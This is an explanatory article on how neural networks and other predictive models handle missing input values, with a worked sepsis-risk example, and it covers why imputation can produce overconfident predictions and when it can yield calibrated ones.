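# Confident predictions from missing inputs, and models that abstain instead

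## What does a neural network do with a sample that has values missing?

Missing data are values that a record has room for but does not contain, such as a blood test that nobody ordered, a survey question that someone skipped, or a reading lost when a sensor failed. Statisticians have studied them for almost a century. In *Missing Data in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, Hippert-Ferrer, Sportisse and colleagues (2025) count a 1932 paper by Samuel Wilks, on how to extract the most information from partly answered questionnaires, among the earliest work. Much of the classical theory is about estimating quantities such as the average income of a population or the effect of a drug. A predictive model instead has to give an answer about one patient, or one stretch of road, from whatever inputs are available.

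A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and passes the results on, until the last layer produces a prediction. A sample is one case to predict, and its features are the input values that describe it.

A hypothetical patient has just arrived in an emergency department. A network estimates her chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from eight features: temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, white cell count, creatinine and lactate. So far a nurse has measured only her heart rate, which is 110 beats a minute.

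### Why a blank stops the arithmetic

A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the bias:

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + b

Suppose the developers have rescaled every feature, a routine step, so that the average patient scores 0 and one standard deviation counts as 1. A heart rate of 110 becomes 1.5. If the neuron's weight for heart rate is 0.8 and its bias is −0.3, the known part of the sum is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.9. The other seven terms are each a weight times a blank. Software usually stores a blank as NaN, "not a number", and adding anything to NaN or multiplying anything by it gives NaN, so the neuron outputs NaN. In an ordinary fully connected network, every first-layer neuron takes in all eight features, so that whole layer and every later one output NaN. One missing value, such as lactate, would be enough to cause this. In training the damage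 lasts, because the error becomes NaN, then the corrections to the weights, then the weights themselves.

A decision tree can handle missing values itself, because it compares one feature at a time with a threshold and can learn during training which branch to take when the value is missing. Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues cite a comparison on four healthcare datasets in which large ensembles of such trees predicted best. A standard neural network has no branch for missing values, so someone has to deal with them first.

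### The usual remedies

The simplest remedy is to drop incomplete cases, and many statistical packages do so by default. In the opening section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, *1.1 The problem of missing data*, a regression on 153 daily air-quality records silently discards 37 of them and returns 116 predictions. Dropping records from a training set wastes data and can bias the result. If the patient in the emergency department has missing values, dropping her record means she gets no prediction.

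Some clinical tools, such as PREDICT v3, which estimates survival in breast cancer, give no estimate when a required input is missing. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* (2026) reports that this affected 23.8 to 25.8 per cent of patients in one cohort. A model abstains when it returns no prediction, whether its output is "I don't know", "indeterminate" or an error message. PREDICT's abstention is crude because it depends only on whether a required input is missing, however little that input might matter for the patient.

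The alternative is imputation, which means replacing each missing value with a substitute. The simplest substitute is a constant. Zero works arithmetically but can be absurd in raw units (a body temperature of 0°C), so developers more often use the feature's average. When features are rescaled to have an average of zero, the two methods are the same, and our patient's input becomes 1.5 for heart rate and 0 for everything else. The network receives the same input as it would for a patient with a fast pulse and a measured lactate that was exactly average.

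Nearest-neighbour imputation fills in missing values from similar cases. It measures the distance between two patients over the features recorded for both, then scales up the result to account for the rest. Only one of our patient's eight features is available, her heart rate, so the formula multiplies the squared difference in heart rate by 8/1, as if the other seven features differed just as much. Her lactate becomes the average lactate of, say, the five training patients whose pulse was closest to 110, regardless of what had raised their pulse. Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues warn that the method may become much less effective when many values are missing. If nothing had been measured, there would be no distance to compute, and another rule would have to supply the values.

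A more ambitious method predicts each feature from all the others in turn. The standard version is multivariate imputation by chained equations, or MICE, which Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, set out step by step:

1. Fill every gap with a value drawn at random from the patients who have one.
2. Take the first incomplete feature, say temperature, and fit a regression that predicts it from the other seven, using the patients whose temperature somebody measured.
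3. Replace the filled-in temperatures with values drawn from that regression.
4. Do the same for blood pressure, then for each remaining incomplete feature. That makes one cycle, and software usually runs 5 to 20.

Unlike filling with the average, MICE uses the relations between features, but it can't create new information. Our patient's lactate comes from a regression on seven other features, six of which were also filled in. However many cycles MICE runs, the only fact it has about her is a heart rate of 110, and the other values describe what is typical of people with that heart rate.

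Step 3 draws a value at random instead of using the regression's best guess, which would distort the data. Van Buuren compares the options on the ozone readings in the air-quality data, in the section *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*. The measured readings have a standard deviation of 33 and a correlation of 0.35 with solar radiation. Filling the gaps with the average lowers the standard deviation to 28.7 and the correlation to 0.30. Filling them with the regression's best guess raises the correlation to 0.39, because every filled-in point lies exactly on the regression line. Van Buuren calls this "probably the most dangerous of all methods described here", since the completed data look better behaved than real data. Adding random noise to each guess repairs most of the distortion. *Predicting missing values* (2026) also argues that imputation is different from prediction and that the most accurate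 single guess is not the best fill. These warnings are about estimating relationships across a dataset, and a fill that would bias such an estimate can still serve a predictor well.

One noisy draw is still one value, and later calculations treat it as if somebody had measured it. Multiple imputation addresses this by repeating the whole procedure M times (20 to 100 is now common, according to Austin and colleagues) to make M completed datasets. The analyst runs the same analysis on each and averages the M results. The variance of that average has two parts:

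total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

W is the ordinary statistical uncertainty within each completed dataset. B is the variance in results between completed datasets, which comes from not knowing the missing values. A single fill gives only one result, so B can't be calculated from it.

### What is missing, and why

A sample's mask records which of its features are observed and which are missing. With 1 for observed and 0 for missing, our patient's mask is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. (Some authors use the opposite convention.) Imputation doesn't change the mask, but a standard network receives only the complete row of eight numbers that imputation produces. It therefore can't distinguish our patient from a fully measured one whose other seven results really were average. The network receives the mask only if developers add it as eight extra inputs, which Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues describe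 as a common recommendation.

Passing on the mask helps most when the gaps themselves carry information, which depends on how they arose. The statistician Donald Rubin sorted these missingness mechanisms into types in 1976, and the field still uses his names:

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the values, observed or not. A laboratory drops a blood sample.
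- **Missing at random.** The chance of a gap depends only on values that are observed. Doctors order fewer tests for older patients, and everyone's age is on file. The name is misleading, since the gaps are not random in the everyday sense.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance of a gap depends on the unseen value itself, even after taking the observed ones into account. A sensor fails to report readings above a certain level.

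Standard multiple imputation assumes the first or second of these. Austin and colleagues point out that no test on the data can tell "at random" from "not at random", because that would require the missing values. Clinicians have to judge which is plausible.

### Gaps in training and gaps at use

Values can be missing from a neural network's training data, from the new sample it makes a prediction for, or from both. Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of an old seismic sensor network whose archive has many gaps, while its modern replacement reports every value. Those gaps complicate training but don't affect the new samples. The neural network used for our patient may have learned from thousands of complete records, but her own record has values missing when a doctor wants a prediction.

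Developers commonly handle missing values in both training and prediction with impute-then-predict. They fill in the training data, train the network on the completed records, and must then apply the same filling rule to each new sample before the network processes it. If the rule fills gaps with an average, it uses the average of the training patients, fixed in advance.

Multiple imputation is hard to use in that last step, when the prediction is for one new patient. According to Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, the standard approach adds her record to the full development dataset, refits the imputation models and repeats the analysis on every completed copy. The hospital must therefore store the development data securely and wait for the computation. The method also requires the outcome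 as an input, and her outcome is what the doctor wants to predict, so the software must first impute that too. Mi and colleagues suggest a single fixed regression fill for publicly deployed tools. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, also write that multiple imputation generally cannot be run for a single individual at deployment. There are good practical reasons to use a single fixed fill, but it has no B, the spread that would have shown how much the prediction depends on her unmeasured lactate.

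The amount of missing data, or the reason it is missing, can also differ between training and use, which is called missingness shift. For example, a research team may chase up every test for its study, while the busy ward that later uses the model may not. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) tested the effect of such a shift on 36 public datasets by deleting 10 or 30 per cent of the values in training and a different share, up to 70 per cent, in testing. Five existing imputers, ranging from the column average to a pretrained model, all kept only 69 to 70 per cent of the accuracy achievable on complete data. The paper's own method, which trains the imputer and the classifier together, kept 82 per cent. In the wider study, how closely an imputer reconstructed the missing values was only weakly related to how well the classifier then predicted (rank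 correlations of about 0.16 to 0.32). These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the models also became less confident. Our patient is missing seven of eight values, a larger share than any in the missingness-shift test.

### What the right answer would be for an unmeasured patient

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. If the network puts the chance of sepsis at 3 per cent, it predicts "no sepsis" with a confidence of 97 per cent. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so about 20 in 100 patients given a 20 per cent chance of sepsis should turn out to have it. The base rate is how common the outcome is before anyone knows anything about the individual. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients in this department have sepsis.

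If the heart rate is missing too, the patient is completely unmeasured. The calibrated estimate of sepsis risk is then the base rate of 10 per cent, which means 90 per cent confidence in "no sepsis". High confidence about an unmeasured sample is therefore not necessarily an error. An estimate of 1 per cent would be overconfident, while 50 per cent would overstate the risk fivefold, even though it may seem cautious.

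The base rate that a model should fall back on depends on whether it uses the mask. Catoire and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Someone with a brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so patients whose answer is missing are more likely to have such an injury. A model that ignores the mask should fall back on the rate among all patients, and one that uses it should fall back on the higher rate among patients who could not answer. Both are legitimate targets, and unlike an abstention, either gives a doctor a number to act on.

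### The claim that imputed models answer in the dark

*PROMISSING* (Kia, Mohammadian Rad and colleagues, 2022), a paper about handling missing values without filling them in, warns that traditional models trained on imputed data "may predict definite outcomes even on completely unmeasured samples". It says these predictions could be catastrophic in autonomous driving, robotic surgery and clinical decision-making. In contrast, it cites a network published in 2016 that can output "I do not know" when a large portion of its inputs is missing.

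The passage comes from the paper's introduction and is part of the argument for a new kind of network layer, not a measured result. The sentence about catastrophic consequences cites no accident or experiment, and the paper's own tests, on synthetic data, public benchmark tables and patients with psychosis, do not involve cars or surgical robots. "Definite" could mean only that the model returns some class where it might have abstained, which is true of almost any standard classifier once the blanks are filled with numbers. It could also mean that the model returns a probability far from the base rate, with nothing measured to justify it. This second claim is much stronger, and whether it is true depends on how the blanks are filled, the training data and the network.

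## Why does a filled-in sample get a confident prediction?

Without the mask, a network can't distinguish a patient whose results are all exactly average from one whose results are all missing and have been replaced with averages. If eight features are each rescaled to average zero, both records are eight zeros, so both patients get the same prediction, no matter how large or well trained the network is.

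Eight average results are a lot of evidence, so they may well justify a confident prediction for the measured patient, whereas the unmeasured patient should get the base rate. A network trained on complete records learns the prediction for the measured patient and gives it to both. This is one way to get the definite predictions on unmeasured samples that Kia and colleagues warn about. A different fill only changes which measured patient's prediction the unmeasured patient gets. The resulting error has several causes, some of which make a prediction wrong without making it overconfident.

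### Predicting at the average

The correct prediction from an incomplete record is a weighted average. Write x for the measured features and m for one possible set of values of the missing ones. Then

P(outcome | x) = Σ P(outcome | x, m) × P(m | x)

where the sum runs over every possible m (for continuous features it becomes an integral). The first factor is the prediction for the completed record. The second is how likely those missing values are in someone with these measured ones. If the gaps themselves carry information, both factors have to take the mask into account as well.

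This is averaging over the missing values, which neural network researchers have known about for decades. *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision* (Ahmad and Tresp, 1992) tested it on recognising hand gestures. Performance fell gradually as more features went missing, but substantially when either the averaging or the weighting by likelihood was left out. A follow-up, *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data* (Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier), warned that replacing an unknown input with its average can be harmful.

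Filling in missing features with their averages means averaging first and predicting once, when the right order is to predict for each possible value and then average the predictions. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) show in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* that the order makes no difference for a linear model whose features are independent. It does matter for a classifier, because the last step uses a curved function to turn a score into a probability between 0 and 1.

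Logistic regression, which amounts to a network with a single neuron, is enough to show the effect. Take eight independent features, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). Give each a weight of 1 and set the intercept to 2:

score = 2 + x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈

probability = σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose this model is exactly right for complete records. If a patient has no measurements, filling in the averages gives a score of 2, and the model predicts a probability of σ(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.88.

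To average over the missing values instead, start with the distribution of the score. Eight independent standard normal features add up to a normal variable with average 0 and variance 8, so the score has average 2 and standard deviation √8 ≈ 2.83. The average of σ over that distribution has no exact formula. However, Muller, Scornet and Josse (2025), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, prove that a simple shrinking rule comes within about 0.036 of it. The rule divides the average score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance that the missing features contribute. With v = 8:

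σ(2 / √(1 + π)) = σ(2 / 2.04) = σ(0.98) ≈ 0.73

Integrating numerically gives 0.726, so the rule is very accurate here. Two patients illustrate the reason for the gap, one with a score a standard deviation above the average and one a standard deviation below. The first has a score of 4.83 and a probability of 0.99, only 0.11 more than at the average score. The second has a score of −0.83 and a probability of 0.30, which is 0.58 less than at the average score, so the mean of their probabilities is lower than the probability at their mean score.

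The filled-in model predicts with 88 per cent confidence but is right only 73 per cent of the time. If the intercept is −2 instead, the outcome is less common, as most diseases are, with a base rate of 27 per cent. The model then predicts a 12 per cent risk for the unmeasured patient, less than half of what it should be.

The effect appears well before every feature is missing. If the measured features add up to zero, the model with intercept 2 still predicts 0.88, however many are missing. The correct probability is about 0.84 with one feature missing and 0.78 with four.

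This cause produces genuine overconfidence. Khosravi and colleagues prove that filling in averages overstates the probability if every possible completion would put it above 50 per cent, and understates it if every completion would put it below. Both errors push the prediction away from 50 per cent. This also happens when completions fall on both sides, if the unknown part of the score is spread symmetrically, as it is here.

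The effect of average filling is harder to predict in a deeper network, because the network's score can curve as an input changes. Sepsis can come with a high or low temperature, so a network may learn that risk is lowest near the average. Filling in the average would then make an unmeasured patient look unusually healthy. With a curve of another shape, it could overstate the patient's risk instead.

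Choosing a better constant doesn't solve the problem. *A primer on linear classification with missing data* (2024) shows that in a linear classifier, a constant fill changes only the intercept for each pattern of missing features, not the weights on the measured features. The right correction shrinks the whole score. Suppose four of the eight features are missing. If the other four add up to +4, the probability should fall from 99.8 to 98.6 per cent, but if they add up to −4, it should rise from 12 to 22 per cent, and no single change of intercept can do both.

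Adding the mask as extra inputs to a logistic regression doesn't solve this problem either. Muller and colleagues point out that it amounts to choosing the best constant to fill in. A network with hidden layers could in principle use the mask to change how much weight it puts on the measured features.

Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the correct average is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, even for logistic regression with a very simple model of the features. People approximate it by sampling or by choosing a model of the features that makes the sum easy. Śmieja and Struski (2018), in *Processing of missing data by neural networks*, do part of the averaging inside the network by having each first-layer neuron output its average response over the possible fills. The later layers still receive a single set of numbers, so the final probability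 may not equal the full average.

All the figures above assume that developers trained the model on complete records and filled gaps only when using it. Training on filled records changes the weights. *Assumption-lean logistic regression with missing covariates* (2026) reports that after zero filling, logistic regression may no longer estimate the coefficients that hold for complete data. The changed weights can help prediction. In simulations by Muller and colleagues with five normally distributed features and about a quarter of the values missing, a logistic regression trained on average-filled records was well calibrated. They excluded samples with every feature missing, so they did not test calibration for patients with no measurements.

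### Copying somebody else's record

Filling with averages ignores how much patients vary. Another approach is to borrow a real record, which does vary, but then the prediction depends on whose record it was. Suppose the software fills the unmeasured patient's eight blanks by copying a random complete record into the same model. Its confidence is above 0.9 whenever the probability is above 0.9 or below 0.1. Since σ(2.20) = 0.9, that means a score above 2.20 or below −2.20. The score still has average 2 and standard deviation 2.83, so:

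- A score of 2.20 is (2.20 − 2) / 2.83 = 0.07 standard deviations above the average, and 47.2 per cent of copied records exceed it.
- A score of −2.20 is (−2.20 − 2) / 2.83 = 1.48 standard deviations below the average, and 6.9 per cent of copied records fall short of it.

In total, the model is over 90 per cent confident about an unmeasured patient 54 per cent of the time, including the 7 per cent of cases in which it is confident that the outcome will *not* occur. Her real chance of the outcome is 73 per cent in every case, because somebody else's record gives no information about her. Only about 67 per cent of the model's highly confident predictions would be correct.

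Comparing average predicted risk with the base rate would not reveal this overconfidence. The copied records are a fair sample of the population, so the average prediction over many unmeasured patients is 0.73, the same as the base rate. The error appears only in a calibration check, which takes the patients who got a prediction of, say, 95 per cent and counts how many had the outcome.

A single random draw from MICE has the same weakness, although its values fit the patient's known values. In simulations by Muller and colleagues, one version of this method recovered the model's coefficients correctly but still predicted comparatively poorly, because each prediction depended on one random fill. Averaging the predictions from many fills fixed most of this. In the eight-feature example, single predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.31 around 0.73. The average of 20 predictions has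 a standard error of about 0.07, and the average of 100 has one of about 0.03.

A more accurate imputer would help only if the missing values were predictable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how well imputers estimate their own uncertainty, notes that some missing values are unpredictable however good the method. In the example, the features are independent, so even a perfect imputer could not infer the missing values from the observed ones.

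### Counting one measurement several times

When imputation predicts the missing features from the measured ones, the emergency patient with a heart rate of 110 gets a slightly raised temperature, breathing rate and lactate, because a fast heart rate tends to occur with all three. The network then receives four abnormal signs that agree with each other, but three of them were estimated from the heart rate and add no independent evidence.

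For example, suppose half the patients are ill and each patient has eight features. Each feature averages 0.5 in the ill and −0.5 in the healthy. Within each group, the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier for complete records is then a logistic regression with a weight of 1 on each feature and an intercept of 0. Now suppose only one feature is measured, and its value is 1.

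1. The correct probability of illness from that one feature is σ(1) ≈ 0.73.
2. The best prediction for each missing feature is 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × (−0.5) ≈ 0.23.
3. With seven such fills, the score is 1 + 7 × 0.23 ≈ 2.62.
4. The classifier's output is σ(2.62) ≈ 0.93.

The rise from 73 to 93 per cent comes entirely from counting one measurement repeatedly, so this is also real overconfidence. Mathematically, it is another form of the gap in the previous example. The prediction at the average completion, given what we know about her, is 0.93, while the average of the predictions is 0.73.

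Here, the crude method of filling the seven blanks with the overall average of 0 gives exactly the right probability, σ(1) ≈ 0.73, because the zeros add nothing to the score. The regression fills are closer on average to the patient's true values, but they give a worse probability. A developer who picks an imputer by how well it reconstructs missing values could therefore end up with the less calibrated model.

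Whether average filling is safe depends on the features as well as the classifier. If the weights and the measured value of 1 stay the same, but the eight features are independent standard normal variables, as in the first example, the right answer is about 0.62 and average filling is overconfident again at 0.73. For features with two values, Khosravi and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many simple models of the features and the outcome match any given logistic regression on complete records. These models can give different predictions for incomplete records, so the classifier alone isn't enough to work out the right prediction for a half-measured patient.

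### Outputs that drift with the number of tests

Many inputs, such as film ratings from 1 to 5 or raw laboratory values, don't average zero. If software fills their gaps with zeros, each zero shifts the sum in the first layer in the same direction, so the output depends on how many features were measured.

Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, named this the variable sparsity problem. They analysed it on the assumption that values go missing completely at random and that weights and features are independent of each other. For one layer without a curved activation, the average output is

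n × w × x × q + b

where n is the number of features, w the average weight, x the average feature value, q the share of features measured and b the average bias. The q is the problem. Take eight features with an average value of 1, an average weight of 0.5 and a bias of −2. A typical patient with all eight measured scores 2, which a logistic output turns into a probability of 0.88. With four measured she scores 0 and gets 0.50. With none she scores −2 and gets 0.12. Nothing about her health has changed.

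Yi and colleagues extend the formula to several layers. For activations such as ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero, they prove only that the output has a lower bound that depends on q, and the proof assumes that the weights are positive on average. In the formula, the drift disappears if every feature has an average of zero, because then x = 0 and q drops out. With ReLU, centring the features makes the lower bound constant but doesn't guarantee a constant output.

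The drift also appeared in real networks. When random sets of test results were hidden for a patient in the PhysioNet 2012 intensive-care data, the predicted probability of dying in hospital rose with the number of results the network received, although there is no such trend in the data. Similar drift appeared in a film recommender and in a network for gene-expression data, even before training.

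Their correction, Sparsity Normalization, multiplies the zero-filled input by the average number of features measured per patient in the training set, then divides it by the number measured for the patient at hand. This scales results up for patients with few measurements and down for patients with many, and it removed most of the drift. They also compared it with other methods on five disease-prediction tasks from Korean health-insurance records, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. For diabetes, zero filling scored 0.912, MICE 0.922 and the corrected version 0.928. The corrected version also scored highest for the other four diseases, by small margins. On the PhysioNet data, it made the predictions steadier but no more accurate.

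The correction can't help a patient with no measurements. Her count is zero, so the method sets it to 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but her inputs are all zeros and scaling doesn't change them. Her prediction still comes from the biases alone.

Drift is an error in the prediction, but it doesn't always make the prediction overconfident. In the example above, the half-measured patient gets 0.50, a less confident prediction than the fully measured patient gets, while the unmeasured patient gets a confident "no". AUROC measures ranking, so the gains Yi and colleagues report don't show that the probabilities became better calibrated.

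### Inputs far from the training data

Some software marks a missing value with an impossible number such as −999. If the placeholder never appeared in the training data, the network processes it as a real measurement. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, −999 is about a thousand standard deviations from a typical value. A weight of only −0.01 would then raise the score by about 10, enough to increase a probability from 50 per cent to 99.995 per cent.

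Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this is a general property of networks built with ReLU units. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. Multiplying almost any input by a growing factor eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity. There, the gap between one class's score and the others grows linearly with distance, so confidence approaches 100 per cent. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes' scores have identical slopes in that region.

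They also enlarged random noise images until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor needed was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the dataset. Even without enlargement, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was on average 83 per cent confident about noise, compared with 95 per cent for real test images. The ten classes are equally common, so the base rate is 10 per cent.

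This explains extreme placeholders, but not average filling. An all-average record lies at the centre of the data, not far out where the theorem applies. Such a record is still unusual, because with eight independent standard normal features, fewer than one real record in 500 would be within a distance of 1 from the centre. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't apply directly to inputs with fixed limits, such as pixels. A placeholder can also be harmless if the network was trained with it. *Knockout* (2024) describes a training method of the same name that replaces random features with a placeholder, and shows that using the placeholder then has the effect of averaging over the missing values.

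However, later work found that predictions tended to move towards one constant answer as inputs became less like those in training. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested this in image and text networks on eight datasets. For a classifier, the constant answer is close to the base rates of the classes. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output was determined by the biases, which training had set to roughly reproduce the base rates.

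That would be the right behaviour for an unmeasured patient, but it is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. They also studied high-dimensional inputs, mainly images, rather than a row of eight test results. The logistic regression in the first example shows that biases needn't match the base rate. When its inputs are all zero, only the intercept is left, and the prediction is 0.88, while the base rate is 0.73.

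Hein's theorem is about ReLU, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution in *Exactness at Inference* against assuming that it covers other activations. They measured a network with GELU units, a smooth alternative, and found that its output kept growing in magnitude on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows without limit on one side and goes flat on the other. Smoothness alone evidently doesn't prevent extreme outputs.

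A Bayesian network, which averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, does better. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that even an approximation that needs little computation stops confidence from climbing towards 100 per cent. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, by the same three researchers, shows that such networks can still be too confident far from the data. The shrinking rule from the first example helps to explain why. The score grows in proportion to distance and its variance in proportion to distance squared, so dividing the score by the square root of the variance gives a constant, not a value that falls to zero. The extension makes the variance grow with the cube of distance, so the prediction goes to maximum uncertainty.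 For two classes that is 50 per cent, which also differs from the base rate of a rare disease.

Unfamiliar fills can also push predictions towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out patches of brain scans and found that the classifier shifted towards predicting "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. They measured this systematic error by comparing how often the model picked each class, not how confident it was.

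A simple linear correction to the classifier's output scores could reduce the bias without retraining. On medical tables with gaps filled by averages, the correction worked better when a separate version was fitted for each proportion of missing features. Choosing among those versions requires a count of the gaps, which a filled-in record no longer contains.

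## When does imputation give the right confidence?

Most of the errors in the previous section came from training a network on complete records and then giving it a filled-in one. Suppose instead that the training records have the same kinds of gaps, filled by the same rule. Say 500 of the training patients had no measurements, and 50 of those had sepsis. Average filling turns all 500 into the same row of eight zeros, so a network that fits its training data closely will give that row a 10 per cent risk. This is the right answer for an unmeasured patient, and the network needs neither the mask nor a way to abstain to produce it.

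A fully measured patient whose results were all exactly average would get the same 10 per cent, which could be badly wrong for her. But such a patient practically never exists if the measurements have enough decimal places, and the strongest defence of imputation relies on this.

### The best prediction for each mask

Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, compare imputation with the best possible predictor for incomplete records. For a yes-or-no outcome, that predictor is

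p*(x, mask) = P(outcome | observed values x, mask)

No other function of the same information has a lower average squared error than p*. Eight features have 2⁸ = 256 possible masks, so p* consists of 256 functions, one for each mask. The function for a patient with only a heart rate takes one number as input. The function for a patient with no measurements takes no input, so it is a constant equal to the share of patients with that mask who have the outcome.

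This predictor is calibrated. Each patient to whom it gives a 20 per cent risk belongs to a group with the same mask and the same observed values. In each of these groups 20 per cent have the outcome, so 20 per cent of all the patients given that risk do. The predictor is also calibrated among patients with any one mask.

### How a constant fill can reach it

*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) proves that even a constant fill can be enough. Suppose only lactate can be missing.

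1. The developer fills every missing lactate with the same constant, such as the average, both in training and at use.
2. The chance that a measured lactate equals this constant to the last decimal place is zero, so a record with exactly that value almost certainly had a gap.
3. At that value, a flexible learner fits the outcomes of patients whose lactate is missing, given their other seven features. At every other value, it fits the outcomes of patients whose lactate was measured. Together, these two fits are p*.

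The constant works as a code for "missing". An impossible value such as −999 is acceptable here because the learner has trained on it, though it is dangerous if a network first receives it after training. If a laboratory rounds its results, −999 has an advantage over the average, since a real lactate value can equal the average but never −999.

The proof assumes that the chance of a missing value depends only on features that are always observed, and that whether the value is missing has no further connection with the outcome. The learner must also be universally consistent, which means its predictions approach the best possible ones as the data grows without limit, whatever the distribution. Some versions of nearest neighbours and decision trees qualify, but logistic regression doesn't.

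Le Morvan and colleagues removed most of the restrictions on how values go missing. In their theorem, any or all of the features can be missing, and the chance that a value is missing can depend on the unseen values. Missing values can be filled in with almost any smooth function of the observed ones. The theorem still requires a universally consistent learner, continuous features, and noise in the outcome that averages zero for every mask and set of observed values.

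Their proof is geometric. With three features, complete records spread through a three-dimensional space. If one feature is missing, the rule computes it from the other two, so the filled records lie on a surface. With two features missing they lie on a curve, and with all three missing they lie at one point. Two surfaces for different missing features normally cross only along a curve, and a record from either surface has zero probability of falling there. We can therefore almost always tell from a filled record's position which features were missing (its mask), so a single function of the filled records can match p* for every mask. Le Morvan and colleagues construct this function starting from the smallest shape, the point for samples with no measurements, so it gives those samples exactly the right base rate.

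The theorem is about numerical outcomes, but according to the paper it also applies to classification if the learner estimates the probability of the outcome. That condition matters for confidence because a model that puts an unmeasured patient's risk of sepsis at 1 per cent predicts the same class as one that puts it at 10 per cent.

With enough suitable training data, impute-then-predict can therefore give the right confidence on unmeasured samples. Confident errors on these samples are not inevitable, though the warning from Kia and colleagues might suggest they are.

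### Why real networks fall short of the theorem

These theorems don't establish how much data a developer needs. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) give an example in *Deep learning with missing data*. A feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the outcome is 3x² plus a little noise, and 30 per cent of the x values are missing at random and filled with 0. The right prediction is about 0 when x is measured and close to 0, but it is 1, the average of 3x², when x is missing. The function to learn is therefore a smooth curve with a jump at 0, which an ordinary network can't reproduce because it computes a continuous function. When Ma and colleagues trained one on 1,000 samples without the mask, its predictions were wrong for a range of values around 0, including measured ones.

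More accurate imputation doesn't remove the problem. Le Morvan and colleagues show that even if each missing value is replaced with its exact average given the observed values, the best prediction function for the filled data generally still has jumps. They recommend training the imputer and the predictor together.

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much predictions improve when imputation is more accurate. They deleted 20 or 50 per cent of the values at random from 19 datasets with numerical outcomes, then combined four imputers with three predictors. They scored both imputers and predictors by R², the share of variation explained. Raising an imputer's R² by 0.1 typically raised the predictor's by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees and the strongest predictor in the study, the gain was about 0.0025. The imputer mattered most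 for the simplest neural network.

These experiments measured accuracy rather than confidence. Muller and colleagues measured calibration, but only for logistic regression. Average filling did well in their simulations with normally distributed features. When some features were curved transformations of normal ones, average filling with the mask added was miscalibrated. When each mask had its own distribution of features, the only method that seemed to approach both the right probabilities and perfect calibration as the training set grew was a separate logistic regression for each mask, fitted only to the patients with that mask. For unmeasured patients, such a model has only an intercept, which gives the base rate.

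In *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels in prediction*, Mertens (2026) shows that these separate models are equivalent to one large logistic regression with interactions between the mask and the features. The interactions let the weight on heart rate change when lactate is missing, which adding the mask without interactions does not allow.

A model can also be well calibrated overall and still predict poorly. In the simulations where masks had different feature distributions, Muller and colleagues found that a method designed for values missing at random was well calibrated but had the least accurate probabilities of any method. In the extreme case, a model that gives every patient the base rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between patients.

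### Giving the network the mask

A network that receives the mask as an extra input no longer has to work out from the filled-in values which ones were missing. Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that adding the mask generally improved predictions, even though they had deleted values at random, so the mask contained no information about the outcome. Shuffling the mask within each sample, which preserved the number of gaps but not their positions, made the neural networks' predictions worse. Their explanation is that the mask acts as a switch, which makes the jumps easier to learn.

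But the mask can also make a model worse. Muller and colleagues found that adding it after imputation often made logistic regression worse on real datasets. Ma and colleagues repeated their example with up to 50 features, of which only one affected the outcome. With 1,000 training samples and many features, a network given the full mask could do worse than one without it. Fifty features have about 10¹⁵ possible masks, so nearly every sample has a different mask, and the network fits accidental patterns in the masks.

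Their solution is the Pattern Embedded Neural Network (PENN), which has three parts. The first processes the filled-in features, as an ordinary network would. The second compresses the mask into a few numbers (four in their simulations with 20 features). The third combines the outputs of the first two to make the prediction. All three parts train together, so masks that call for similar predictions can end up with similar numbers. PENN works with any imputation method.

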